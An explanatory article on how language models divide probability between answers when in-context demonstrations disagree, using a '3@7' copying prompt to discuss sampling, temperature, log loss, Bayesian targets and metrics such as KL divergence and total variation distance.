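# How language models respond to prompts whose examples disagree

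## Prompts whose examples disagree

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. People often steer one by putting worked examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt gives several inputs with their outputs, then a final input with no output, and the model supplies the missing output, usually in line with the examples. In most of these prompts the examples follow one rule, but in some they don't, for example because a clerk mislabelled two records, two annotators judged borderline cases differently, or a researcher mixed two tasks on purpose. The model still produces an answer, and researchers disagree about what determines it.

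A demonstration is an example in the prompt that pairs an input with an output, and the query is the prompt's last input. Demonstrations conflict when they have the same or similar inputs but no single rule under consideration can produce all their outputs. The prompt's mixture ratio is the share of demonstrations that support each competing answer.

### The "3@7" prompt

A very small prompt is enough to show the problem:

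```
5@2=5
1@8=1
4@9=9
6@3=6
2@9=2
8@4=8
4@6=4
7@5=5
3@7=
```

Six of the eight demonstrations copy the number before the "@" and two copy the number after it, so the mixture ratio is 75 per cent to 25 per cent. The answer to the query is 3 if the model copies the first number and 7 if it copies the second. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced this format, mixing demonstrations of these two copying tasks with demonstrations that added the numbers.

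The symbol "@" has no settled meaning in arithmetic, so a model has little reason to favour 3 or 7 in advance. Neither number occurs as an output above the query, so a model cannot reach either answer by repeating an earlier output. The rules "copy the larger number" and "copy the smaller number" each fit only four of the eight lines. The line nearest the query belongs to the minority.

### From a prompt to an answer

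The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the opening "So long and thanks for", the textbook's illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. The full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution.

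The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the values are positive and sum to one. A procedure picks a token from this distribution and adds it to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Models that generate text this way are called autoregressive.

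The example prompt asks for a single digit because of this loop. A single digit is usually one token, so the probabilities of 3 and 7 can be compared in one distribution. In a longer answer, each chosen token becomes part of the context and influences the tokens after it, so the output tends to settle on one of the demonstrated tasks after the first token. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse.

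Sampling means picking a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe it as a lookup on a line of length one. Suppose a model gives 3 a probability of 0.75 and 7 a probability of 0.25. The stretch from 0 to 0.75 represents 3, and the rest represents 7. The computer draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and prints the digit for the stretch where that number falls. Over many runs, about a quarter of the answers will be 7.

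Most systems let the user reshape the distribution before the draw with a setting called temperature, written *T*. It divides every logit before the softmax. If *z* stands for the logits, token *v* gets the probability

$$p_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, higher values flatten it, and lower values shift probability towards the most likely token. When only two answers have appreciable probability, a temperature of *T* raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1/*T*. The table applies this to two imaginary models, one that gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.75 at temperature 1 and one that gives it 0.55.

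| Temperature | Probability of 3, first model | Probability of 3, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 3 every time | 3 every time |

The formula is undefined at temperature zero because it would require dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually takes the most probable token instead, which is called greedy decoding. This can mislead anyone studying conflicting demonstrations. At temperature zero, both models in the table would always answer 3, and so would a third model that gave 3 a probability of 0.99. An experimenter who sees 3 in all of a hundred runs therefore cannot tell whether it was barely ahead of another answer or nearly certain.

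Other common settings can also hide a minority answer. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. At that threshold, a model that gave 3 a probability of 0.92 would never print 7. Seeing the mixture requires reading the probabilities, where the software exposes them, or sampling many times at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off.

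### What training rewards

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, argues that a model's output is the whole probability distribution over the next word and that choosing a word from it is a separate decision. The paper therefore objects to the common description of a model as predicting the next best word. The training objective supports this reading. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. Suppose a context recurs in the training text and one word follows it three times in four. If the model gives that word probability *p*, its average penalty is −0.75 ln *p* − 0.25 ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is exactly 0.75. Aboulalaâ concludes that a continuation which is correct in 45 per cent of such contexts should appear 45 per cent of the time, and that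 always writing it over-represents it.

Training rewards a model for matching how documents that begin in a given way tend to continue, across a whole body of text. The right probability for 3 in the "3@7" prompt therefore depends on how similar lists usually continue, and it need not equal the 75 per cent frequency within the prompt. If lists with two odd entries are mostly lists with two typing errors, the next entry will nearly always follow the majority, and a model that has learned this will give 3 a probability far above 0.75. If such lists mostly come from processes that choose at random between two rules, 0.75 is about right.

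A well-trained model could respond to conflicting demonstrations in either of two ways. In matching, it gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations, while in majority choice it puts nearly all the probability on the answer that appears in most of them. Which response the demonstrations justify depends on what one assumes about how they arose.

### Learning without changing the weights

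The "3@7" prompt does not change the model's weights. Its demonstrations change only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes on the way to its output. Jurafsky and Martin stress that whatever a model picks up this way disappears when the conversation ends. Researchers still call this process learning, or more specifically in-context learning, because the demonstrations can produce competent performance on a task the model had not encountered in that form.

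Almost all current language models are transformers, in which demonstrations affect the answer through an operation called attention. The network holds a list of numbers for each position in the text, and attention replaces each list with a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The model predicts what follows "3@7=" from the list at the final position. The eight lines above can affect this prediction only through the weighted averages, so unequal weights are one way some demonstrations could count for more than others.

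Demonstrations also show the form of the output as well as a rule. In the eight lines, the output is a single digit, follows an equals sign, and is one of the two numbers in the input. Jurafsky and Martin suspect that demonstrations help mainly by showing the task and the format, more than by supplying correct answers. The demonstrations in the "3@7" prompt agree on the form of the output and differ only on which of the two numbers to copy. A model may therefore give almost no probability to anything except 3 and 7, and still divide its probability between those two in any proportion.

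### Base models and chat models

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Jurafsky and Martin use an example to show that continuing a text is different from obeying it. When an early base model was given the instruction "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued in English with a sentence about a dog that crossed the road. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses ranked by people or other models, and often on problems whose answers a program can check.

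For a base model, the "3@7" prompt is an unfinished document. A chat model normally receives the same nine lines formatted as a user message that an assistant must answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that chat models often open with words like "Certainly" or "Sure". When they do, the probability distribution over the first token gives little information about 3 or 7.

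The further training also affects how widely a model spreads its probability. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes chat models' outputs as more uniform than those of their base models, and Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, report a similar concentration on single answers. We therefore can't assume, without testing, that a result about one kind of model holds for the other. Base models give a cleaner test of matching, because their only training objective rewards correct frequencies.

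### Disagreement, contradiction and ambiguity

Writers often mean different things by conflict in a prompt. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the usual classification, which has three types. In inter-context conflict, parts of the prompt contradict each other. In context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In intra-memory conflict, the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. These categories cover stated facts and retrieved documents as well as demonstrations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) applies the first two to demonstrations.

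The "3@7" prompt is a case of inter-context conflict, but its examples clash only if one simple rule is supposed to have produced them all. The lines 5@2=5 and 4@9=9 can both be true, unlike two statements that give different capitals for the same country. A sufficiently contrived rule, such as "copy the first number except in 4@9 and 7@5", fits all eight examples. That is why the definition of conflicting demonstrations refers to the rules under consideration. If the prompt instead repeated one input with two different outputs, no rule that gives each input a single output could fit, however contrived.

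If every "@" is replaced with a plus sign and all eight lines copy the first number (5+2=5, 1+8=1, and so on down to the query 3+7=), the demonstrations agree with each other but contradict the model's prior preference. This is the answer it favours before it sees any demonstration, here 10. Experimenters often create this situation by flipping labels, for instance marking every hostile film review "positive" and every friendly one "negative".

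A model's prior preference can affect how it responds to conflicting demonstrations, so evidence from demonstrations that contradict such a preference is relevant here. If six lines added the numbers and two copied the first, a high probability for 10 could reflect the six lines, the ordinary arithmetic in the training text, or both. Prompts with unanimous demonstrations help to separate these influences because they show how many examples it takes to overturn a preference of a given strength. They cannot show how a model divides its probability between two rules when it has no prior preference for either.

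Ambiguous examples differ from conflicting ones because more than one rule fits all of them. In the prompt 4@4=4, 6@6=6, 9@9=9, for instance, the rule could be to copy the left number or the right one, and the model has to choose between them only when it gets a query such as 3@7. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts of roughly this type, in which several rules explain nearly all the examples and one decisive example rules out the alternative. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes the same distinction between ambiguous demonstrations and identifying ones, which fit only one rule.

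An ambiguous prompt and a conflicting prompt can both produce an even split between 3 and 7, so the split alone does not show which kind of prompt caused it. Adding another example can distinguish them. With 5@2=5 added, only one of the two rules fits all the examples in the ambiguous prompt, but adding another line that copies the first number in the conflicting "3@7" prompt only raises the share of such lines from six in eight to seven in nine.

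### Four views

Researchers have offered four main accounts of what a model does with conflicting demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues support the first, in which the model carries out the demonstrated tasks side by side and blends their answers roughly in proportion to each task's share of the examples. In the second, the model treats each demonstration as evidence about which rule produced the prompt, so a modest majority can justify much more confidence than its share suggests. The third is that prior knowledge outweighs the examples, which mostly help the model locate a task it could already do. Jiao and colleagues come closest to the fourth, in which the answer depends on position and copying. Some demonstrations get more weight because of their position, and a single example in the wrong place, such as the 7@5=5 just above the query, can pull the answer away from the majority.

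## The answer the examples justify, and how to measure departures from it

We can judge a model's response to the "3@7" prompt by comparing it with that of a Bayesian observer, who starts with a probability for each possible explanation of the list and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. The observer must also make an assumption about how the eight lines arose, and the answer depends on that assumption. Under one reasonable assumption, the next line should show a 3 with probability 0.70, and under another, with probability of about 0.90.

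### Each line picks its own rule

Suppose the writer of the list picked a rule separately for each line, copying the first number with a fixed probability θ and the second number otherwise. The observer does not know θ. Each line then resembles the flip of a biased coin. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with Bayesian predictions in this case.

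For any given θ, the probability of the observed sequence is θ⁶(1 − θ)², because six lines copy the first number and two copy the second. Gupta and colleagues start from a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After the eight lines, the plausibility of each value is proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)², a curve that peaks at 0.75. To predict the next line, the observer averages θ over the whole curve:

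$$P(3\mid\text{list})=\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\cdot\theta^6(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^6(1-\theta)^2\,d\theta}=\frac{7!\,2!/10!}{6!\,2!/9!}=\frac{7}{10}$$

Statisticians call this number the posterior predictive, the probability a Bayesian observer gives to the next outcome after seeing the evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models revise predictions during a conversation, uses the general formula for coins, (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). For the list, that is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2).

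The uniform prior has the same effect as adding one line of each kind. It pulls the answer towards one half, but less so as the list grows, so 60 lines against 20 give 61/82, or 0.744. Under this prior, matching is almost exactly right for long lists and slightly too confident for short ones. If the observer's earlier experience instead gave a prior equivalent to ten lines of each kind, the same eight lines would justify only 16/28, or 0.57.

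The calculation specifies a target output but doesn't imply anything about how a network reaches it. Gupta and colleagues add the same caveat and ask only whether models' predictions behave as Bayesian predictions would.

### One rule throughout, with some wrong outputs

Now suppose that a single rule produced the whole list, that the two copying rules were equally likely beforehand, and that each output has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A wrong output shows the other number. If the rule is "copy the first number", six outputs are right and two are wrong, which has probability 0.9⁶ × 0.1². If the rule is "copy the second number", two are right and six are wrong. The odds are therefore

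$$\frac{0.9^6\times 0.1^2}{0.9^2\times 0.1^6}=\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{6-2}=9^4=6561\text{ to }1$$

Each line that copies the first number multiplies the odds of the first-number rule by nine, and each line that copies the second divides them by nine. The two minority lines cancel two of the majority lines, which leaves four factors of nine. The first-number rule therefore has a probability of 6561/6562, or about 0.9998, so the correct output for the query is almost certainly 3.

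The next written output is less certain than the rule because it may be a mistake. It will be 3 if the first-number rule holds and the output is right, or if the second-number rule holds and the output is wrong. The probability of a 3 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9998 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.90. This is the relevant target for a base model, which is trained to predict what the next line shows. For someone who wants the list corrected, the relevant figure is 0.9998, the probability that the first-number rule holds.

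*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* gives the general form of this calculation. The posterior probability of a task is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each demonstration under that task. The paper proves that when one task produced all the demonstrations, the evidence for any rival task shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The rest of the prompt, such as an instruction, can shift the odds only by a bounded factor, so enough demonstrations will outweigh it. One of Samanta and colleagues' tests has a similar structure. A simulated film viewer belongs to one of four types throughout, and the ideal prediction averages the four types' rating habits, weighted by each type's posterior probability.

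The assumed error rate matters a great deal, as the following figures for the six-to-two list show.

| Chance that an output is wrong | Odds for the first-number rule | Probability that 3 is correct | Probability that the next line shows 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 96 million to 1 | above 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 6,561 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 81 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 40% | about 5 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

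An experimenter can tell the two assumptions apart by changing the length of the list. With one rule and a known error rate, only the difference between the two counts matters. Lists with four lines against none, six against two, and 104 against 100 all give odds of 6,561 to 1 for the majority rule and a probability of 0.90 that the next line will match it. If the rule is chosen separately for each line, the probabilities for the same three lists are 0.83, 0.70 and 0.51.

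The assumptions, however, are closer than they look. The 0.90 depends on knowing the error rate in advance, and two apparent errors in eight lines is more than expected at a 10 per cent rate. If the observer believes in a single rule but considers every error rate from zero to one half equally plausible, the chance that a line copies the first number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which is the uniform prior again. The next line then shows 3 with probability 0.70, while 3 is correct with probability 0.91. A confident prediction of the majority answer is therefore justified only if errors are rare and the observer has reason to think so.

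An observer may also be unsure which process produced the list. If the observer gives equal prior weight to a rule being picked separately for each example and to a single rule being followed with 10 per cent errors, the prediction for the six-to-two list is 0.78. This is close to the 75 per cent share in the demonstrations, although the calculation does not copy that share. A model that outputs about 0.75 on one short prompt could therefore be matching the share or averaging over several explanations.

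### Why log loss rewards the true frequency

Log loss is the name for the penalty that pretraining minimises, the one that was smallest at 0.75 for a word that came next three times in four. More generally, if 3 follows in a fraction *q* of comparable contexts and the model gives it probability *p*, the average loss is

$$L(p)=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which equals zero only when *p* = *q*. Stating the true probability is therefore the only way to get the best expected score, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classifiers, adds that log loss heavily penalizes assigning a near-zero probability to the outcome that occurs.

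Accuracy lacks this property. The table below takes a true probability of 0.7, the value that suits the six-to-two list when each line picks its own rule:

| Stated probability of 3 | Average log loss | Accuracy from naming the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | depends on how ties break |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 70% |
| 1.00 | infinite | 70% |

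Accuracy is the same for a prediction of 0.70 as for one of 0.99. Log loss is more than twice as high for 0.99, because it heavily penalizes such a confident prediction in the three cases in ten that go the other way.

A system that has to commit to one answer should instead choose the most probable one. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) works out the best strategy for a game in which a player gathers evidence about which of several buttons is biased and then picks one. That strategy always ends with picking the button with the highest posterior probability, though it succeeds only 67.8 per cent of the time on average. In the copying example, always answering 3 would be right 70 per cent of the time, while drawing answers at random with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would be right only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent, of the time.

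*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast between pretraining and evaluation. It describes pretraining as density estimation, the attempt to reproduce the distribution of a body of text. Most benchmarks, however, award one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, which favours the best single guess.

All this describes the best possible predictor, which real training only approaches. Kalai and colleagues note that a base model would need a prohibitive amount of data to match its training distribution exactly. In *Spectrum Tuning*, which presents a method for training models on varied outputs, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) say that log loss leads to good probability estimates when a model sees each example no more than about once, before it can start to memorise.

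Some evidence suggests that base models get reasonably close. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that they are remarkably well calibrated over the meanings of whole answers, and explains this by a mathematical link between low loss and calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. But calibration is a weaker property than matching. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that spread its probability evenly over all texts would have no error on their measure of calibration, despite having learned nothing about language. A good calibration score over thousands of questions therefore cannot show how a model responds to a particular six-to-two list.

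### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outputs,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and swapping them usually changes its value. Average log loss exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence with the true frequencies as *P* and the model's probabilities as *Q*. In their experiments on task superposition, where one distribution gives substantial probability to several tasks' answers, Xiong and colleagues instead use the model's probabilities as *P* and the demonstration shares as *Q*.

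The order of the two distributions affects which errors the divergence penalizes. If the demonstrations split 75 to 25 and a model gives the majority answer a probability of 1, the divergence with the model first is ln(1/0.75), or only 0.29 nats, because answers the model gives zero probability add nothing to the sum. With the demonstrations first, it is infinite. Putting the model first can therefore produce a small divergence even when the model ignores one of the tasks, which is a serious drawback in a measure of superposition.

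Summed over all outputs, it is also infinite if the model puts any probability on an output that no demonstration supports, because that output's share is zero, and a softmax gives every token some probability. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by applying the formula only to the tasks' correct answers. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had the same problem in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, where some options have a true probability of zero. They chose Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Sorensen and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and is always finite.

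### A worked case

Xiong and colleagues report the probabilities for one prompt that contained equal numbers of addition problems answered in digits, English, French and Spanish, so each kind has a share of 0.25.

| Model's probability | Term in the KL sum | Probability after rescaling | Distance from 0.25 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5217 | 0.384 | 0.532 | 0.282 |
| 0.1316 | −0.084 | 0.134 | 0.116 |
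| 0.1110 | −0.090 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| 0.2169 | −0.031 | 0.221 | 0.029 |
| Total: 0.9812 | 0.18 | 1.000 | 0.56 |

The KL sum is about 0.18 nats. The four probabilities add up to 0.9812, and the missing 0.0188 belongs to other outputs. Dividing each probability by 0.9812 makes them sum to one and gives a KL divergence of 0.20 nats, so the difference is small in this case.

It can be large when a model puts more of its probability elsewhere. If *S* is the total probability on the demonstrated tasks' answers, then

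$$\text{unscaled sum}=S\times(\text{KL after rescaling}+\ln S)$$

and ln *S* is negative whenever *S* is below one. Suppose a model gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.10 and the other 0.60 to irrelevant outputs. The unscaled sum is 4 × 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25), or −0.37. A true KL divergence can never be negative, so such a result shows that the sum has left out part of the distribution.

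A result of zero can mislead even more. Suppose two tasks have equal shares, and a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to one task's answer, 0 to the other's, and 0.5 to irrelevant outputs. The unscaled sum is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero, the same score as a perfect match, even though the model never gives the second task's answer. The formula Xiong and colleagues print has no rescaling step, so a low value needs to be checked against the probability on other outputs.

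### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\delta(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. In the worked case the differences after rescaling add up to 0.56, so the distance is 0.28. This means that 28 per cent of the probability would have to move from the favoured answer to the other three to make the shares equal. If the irrelevant outputs count as a fifth category and nothing is rescaled, the distance is 0.29. Gupta and colleagues use this measure for coin flips and dice.

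Rare answers have little effect on the distance. If one task supplies 1 per cent of the demonstrations, a model that gives that task's answer no probability may be only 0.01 away from the target. The distance also has no sign. When the demonstrations split 75 to 25, a model that gives the majority answer a probability of 0.95 and a model that gives it 0.55 are both 0.20 away, though the first exaggerates the majority and the second understates it.

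Lovering and colleagues separate these cases by subtracting the target's entropy from the model's. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads. The model at 0.95 scores −0.52 bits because it is too concentrated, and the model at 0.55 scores +0.18 bits because it is too diffuse. This measure also misses some errors, because it ignores which answer gets the probability. A model that swapped the shares and gave the majority answer 0.25 would score zero.

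Both distances need a target, and the choice of target can determine whether a model counts as accurate. A model that gives 3 a probability of 0.70 is 0.05 from the demonstration shares, 0.20 from the prediction for one rule with 10 per cent errors, and exactly right if the rule is chosen separately for each line and the prior is uniform. Samanta and colleagues point out that a single next-flip probability is the average of a person's or model's possible beliefs about a coin, so it does not show how uncertain those beliefs are. They therefore report the absolute error for coins and use total variation distance only when a model states a full distribution.

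### The slope against the mixture ratio

Each prompt gives one point on a plot of the model's probability for an answer against the share of demonstrations that support it. Varying the mixture ratio across prompts gives a curve. Matching produces a straight line through the origin with a slope of 1. If the rule is chosen separately for each demonstration and the prior is uniform, the ideal slope for *n* demonstrations is *n*/(*n* + 2), which is 0.8 for eight demonstrations. A model that ignores the demonstrations has a slope of 0, and one that always chooses the majority answer has a step at a share of one half.

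A fitted slope should not replace the curve. If the ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best straight line through a perfect step has a slope of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.87. A reader could mistake these values for slightly exaggerated matching. Even when the slope is 1, the line can sit too high or too low because the model has a prior preference for one task.

Plotting log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), on both axes and fitting a line helps to separate these effects. Matching still gives a slope of 1. A constant preference for one answer moves the line up or down, and a slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates majorities. Halving the temperature doubles the slope, so a model that matches perfectly at temperature 1 will appear to exaggerate majorities at 0.5.

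*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) applies a similar analysis to sentence completion, comparing models' probabilities for each word with the share of people who supplied it. It reports a coefficient of 0.244 for the relation between models' log-odds and people's answers. Models gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three in four people supplied. These answers were not in the prompt, so the result concerns knowledge of language rather than demonstrations, but it shows that models' probabilities can clearly rise with the shares and still be far from matching them.

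Another reason to test several ratios is that a method that always gives the same probability can be nearly correct at one of them. Lovering and colleagues include a baseline that always gives the more numerous option a probability of 0.7. For quantities of 51 and 98, the correct probability is 0.66, so the baseline is almost right, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.06. At 99 to 1, where the correct probability is 0.99, it would be badly wrong.

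### Measures that look only at the leading answers

Some measures ignore exact probabilities. For a prompt with *K* tasks, Xiong and colleagues define *r* as the number of the tasks' correct answers that appear among the model's *K* most probable outputs. In the worked case *r* is 4, because the 0.0188 left for all other outputs is less than the smallest of the four probabilities. A high *r* shows that the demonstrated answers rank above irrelevant ones, but not that each has substantial probability. Answers at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005 would also give an *r* of 4 if every other output were less likely.

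Accuracy against the majority rule is how often a model gives the answer that most demonstrations support. Jiao and colleagues measure it on pairs of prompts that differ in one demonstration, which follows the same rule as the others in one version and a different rule in the other. For four-example prompts on arithmetic with an unknown operator, they combine 60 queries, four positions for the differing demonstration and three random trials to get 720 comparisons for each model. Comparing the two versions separates errors caused by the conflict from those a model makes even when the demonstrations agree. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, answered only 75 per cent of the eight-example prompts correctly when there was no conflict.

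Accuracy also depends on how the system picks its output. If a model gives a direct one-token answer and its probabilities exactly match a seven-to-one split in the examples, it would score 100 per cent under greedy decoding, which Jiao and colleagues use, and 87.5 per cent on average under sampling at temperature 1. A reader could not tell from either score alone whether the model was matching the split or choosing the majority answer with occasional mistakes.

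The figures below show these measures for five imaginary models, given a prompt in which 75% of the demonstrations answer 3 and 25% answer 7. Any probability not on 3 or 7 is spread thinly over many other outputs.

| Probabilities of 3 and 7 | KL sum, model first, unscaled | Total variation distance after rescaling | Tasks in the top two | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
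| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.30 and 0.10 | −0.37 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 2 | 7 |

The count of tasks is the same for all five models, and greedy accuracy differs only for the fifth. Total variation distance after rescaling is zero, a perfect score, for the fourth model, even though that model gives 60 per cent of its probability to outputs that fit neither rule.

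Accuracy measures how often a model departs from the majority rule, but not which rule it follows instead. Jiao and colleagues therefore look at the cases where changing one demonstration turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and count how many of the wrong answers follow the changed demonstration's rule. On the arithmetic task, 81 per cent did for Qwen3-4B and 71 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. This is good evidence that the errors were not random, because the task allowed three operators, and a model that picked at random between the two wrong ones would follow the changed demonstration's rule about half the time.

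The measure does not show how common errors are, since the share can be the same whether there are ten errors or five hundred. It also needs a task with more than two plausible answers. In the "3@7" prompt, almost every answer other than 3 will be 7, so the share would be close to 100 per cent whatever the cause.

### What rescaling hides

Researchers often rescale probabilities to see how a model divides them between the relevant answers. The rescaled figures can come from a very small part of the distribution, so Lovering and colleagues report the total probability on valid options separately. In their problems about drawing coloured marbles, base models gave the valid colours between 30 and 54 per cent of the total probability. They consider a total of around 30 per cent too low for clear conclusions, and one above about 75 per cent high enough to start examining how the model divides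 it. Sorensen and colleagues found a total of about 50 per cent on valid options in base models given a description of the task but no examples.

Some of the probability that seems to be on irrelevant completions may be on the right answer written differently. Lovering and colleagues add the probabilities of "red" and "Red", with and without a space in front. A "3" with a space before it should likewise count as a 3. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation leaves out unexpected completions, such as a coin landing on its edge, though they checked that these had low probability in their experiments.

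The method of rescaling matters too. Linear rescaling divides each answer's probability by the total for all the listed answers, which preserves their ratio. Gupta and colleagues contrast it with a method from earlier work that applies a softmax to the probabilities themselves:

$$\text{linear: }\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\qquad\qquad\text{softmax: }\frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_j e^{p_j}}$$

If 3 has a probability of 0.03 and 7 has 0.01, linear rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25, while applying a softmax to the probabilities gives 0.505 and 0.495. Gupta and colleagues show that the softmax version approaches equal shares whenever the original probabilities are small. It also distorts large probabilities: 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.62 and 0.38, and with two answers, even a probability of 1 becomes 0.73. The distortion comes from exponentiating numbers that are already probabilities. Applying a softmax to the answers'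 logits instead gives the same result as linear rescaling.

Linear rescaling can still change a conclusion. In the sentence-completion study, the models' raw probabilities were too low for words that most people supplied. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities over the listed answers, those for the most popular words may have been slightly too high. Reporting the rescaled distribution along with the listed answers' total probability before rescaling lets a reader see both effects.

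### What averaging hides

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 prompts, each with a 75 to 25 split. On 75 of them the model gives the majority answer a probability of 1, and on the other 25 it gives the minority answer a probability of 1. The average probability for the majority answer is 0.75, as matching would produce, but the model never divided its probability between the two answers. Small differences in the query or the order of the lines could determine which answer it favors.

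Measuring each prompt before averaging avoids this problem. In this example, the total variation distance is 0.25 for 75 prompts and 0.75 for 25, so its average is 0.375, whereas true matching would give zero. Xiong and colleagues plot output against mixture ratio using averages over 100 queries, which alone could not rule out all-or-nothing choices. But their plots for equal mixtures show the spread across individual prompts, and in every set of tasks, at least two tasks had appreciable median probabilities. Strict all-or-nothing choice could produce that only if the model chose each of two answers on almost exactly half the prompts, so it is an unlikely explanation for the equal-mixture results.

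The opposite mistake is to attribute randomness in an experiment to the model. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines a procedure for estimating a model's prior about coins. In each round, the model sees a number of heads and estimates the result of further tosses, and its answer determines the next prompt. If the model drew its answers from a posterior distribution, the long-run results would reveal its prior. Earlier work using this procedure found that results clustered at the extremes, as if the prior were that a given coin always lands the same way.

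The paper shows that a model without a strange prior belief could produce the same pattern. If the model always uses the observed share of heads as its estimate, randomness in the procedure makes the count drift from round to round. Once the count reaches all heads or all tails, the estimate is 1 or 0, so the count stays there.

Even a full set of probabilities for one prompt may fit several explanations. Lovering and colleagues note that when a prompt has 51 of the first option and 98 of the second, a model that puts all its probability on the second could be choosing the larger number or the later option. They can classify a model's behaviour only over a large, balanced set of problems. For conflicting demonstrations, that means swapping which task is in the majority and shuffling their order.

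### Answers longer than one token

The "3@7" prompt needs a single digit, but many answers take several tokens. In the worked case, the French and Spanish answers to 91 + 83 are "cent soixante-quatorze" and "ciento setenta y cuatro". A first token could fit more than one answer, so its probability may overstate the support for any of them. The probability of a whole answer *o*, made up of tokens *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, is a product:

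$$P(o\mid\text{prompt})=P(o_1\mid\text{prompt})\prod_{i=2}^{n}P(o_i\mid\text{prompt},o_1,\dots,o_{i-1})$$

The probability of an answer that spans several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the first token has a probability of 0.30 and three later tokens have 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, the answer's probability is 0.25. Xiong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both use this rule. Even a coin flip can require it, since some models split "tails" into two tokens while "heads" needs one. The product covers only one exact wording, so "one hundred seventy-four" and "one hundred and seventy-four" count as different outputs unless the researcher adds their probabilities together. Longer answers have more possible variants, so leaving variants out can make a model appear to prefer digits to words.

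Samanta and colleagues avoid long answers by turning each question into multiple choice and reading the probabilities of the option letters. Models may favour a letter because of its position, so the researchers ask each question several times, rotating the answers until each has appeared under every letter. However, the model now chooses from a list instead of continuing the pattern, which may test a different ability.

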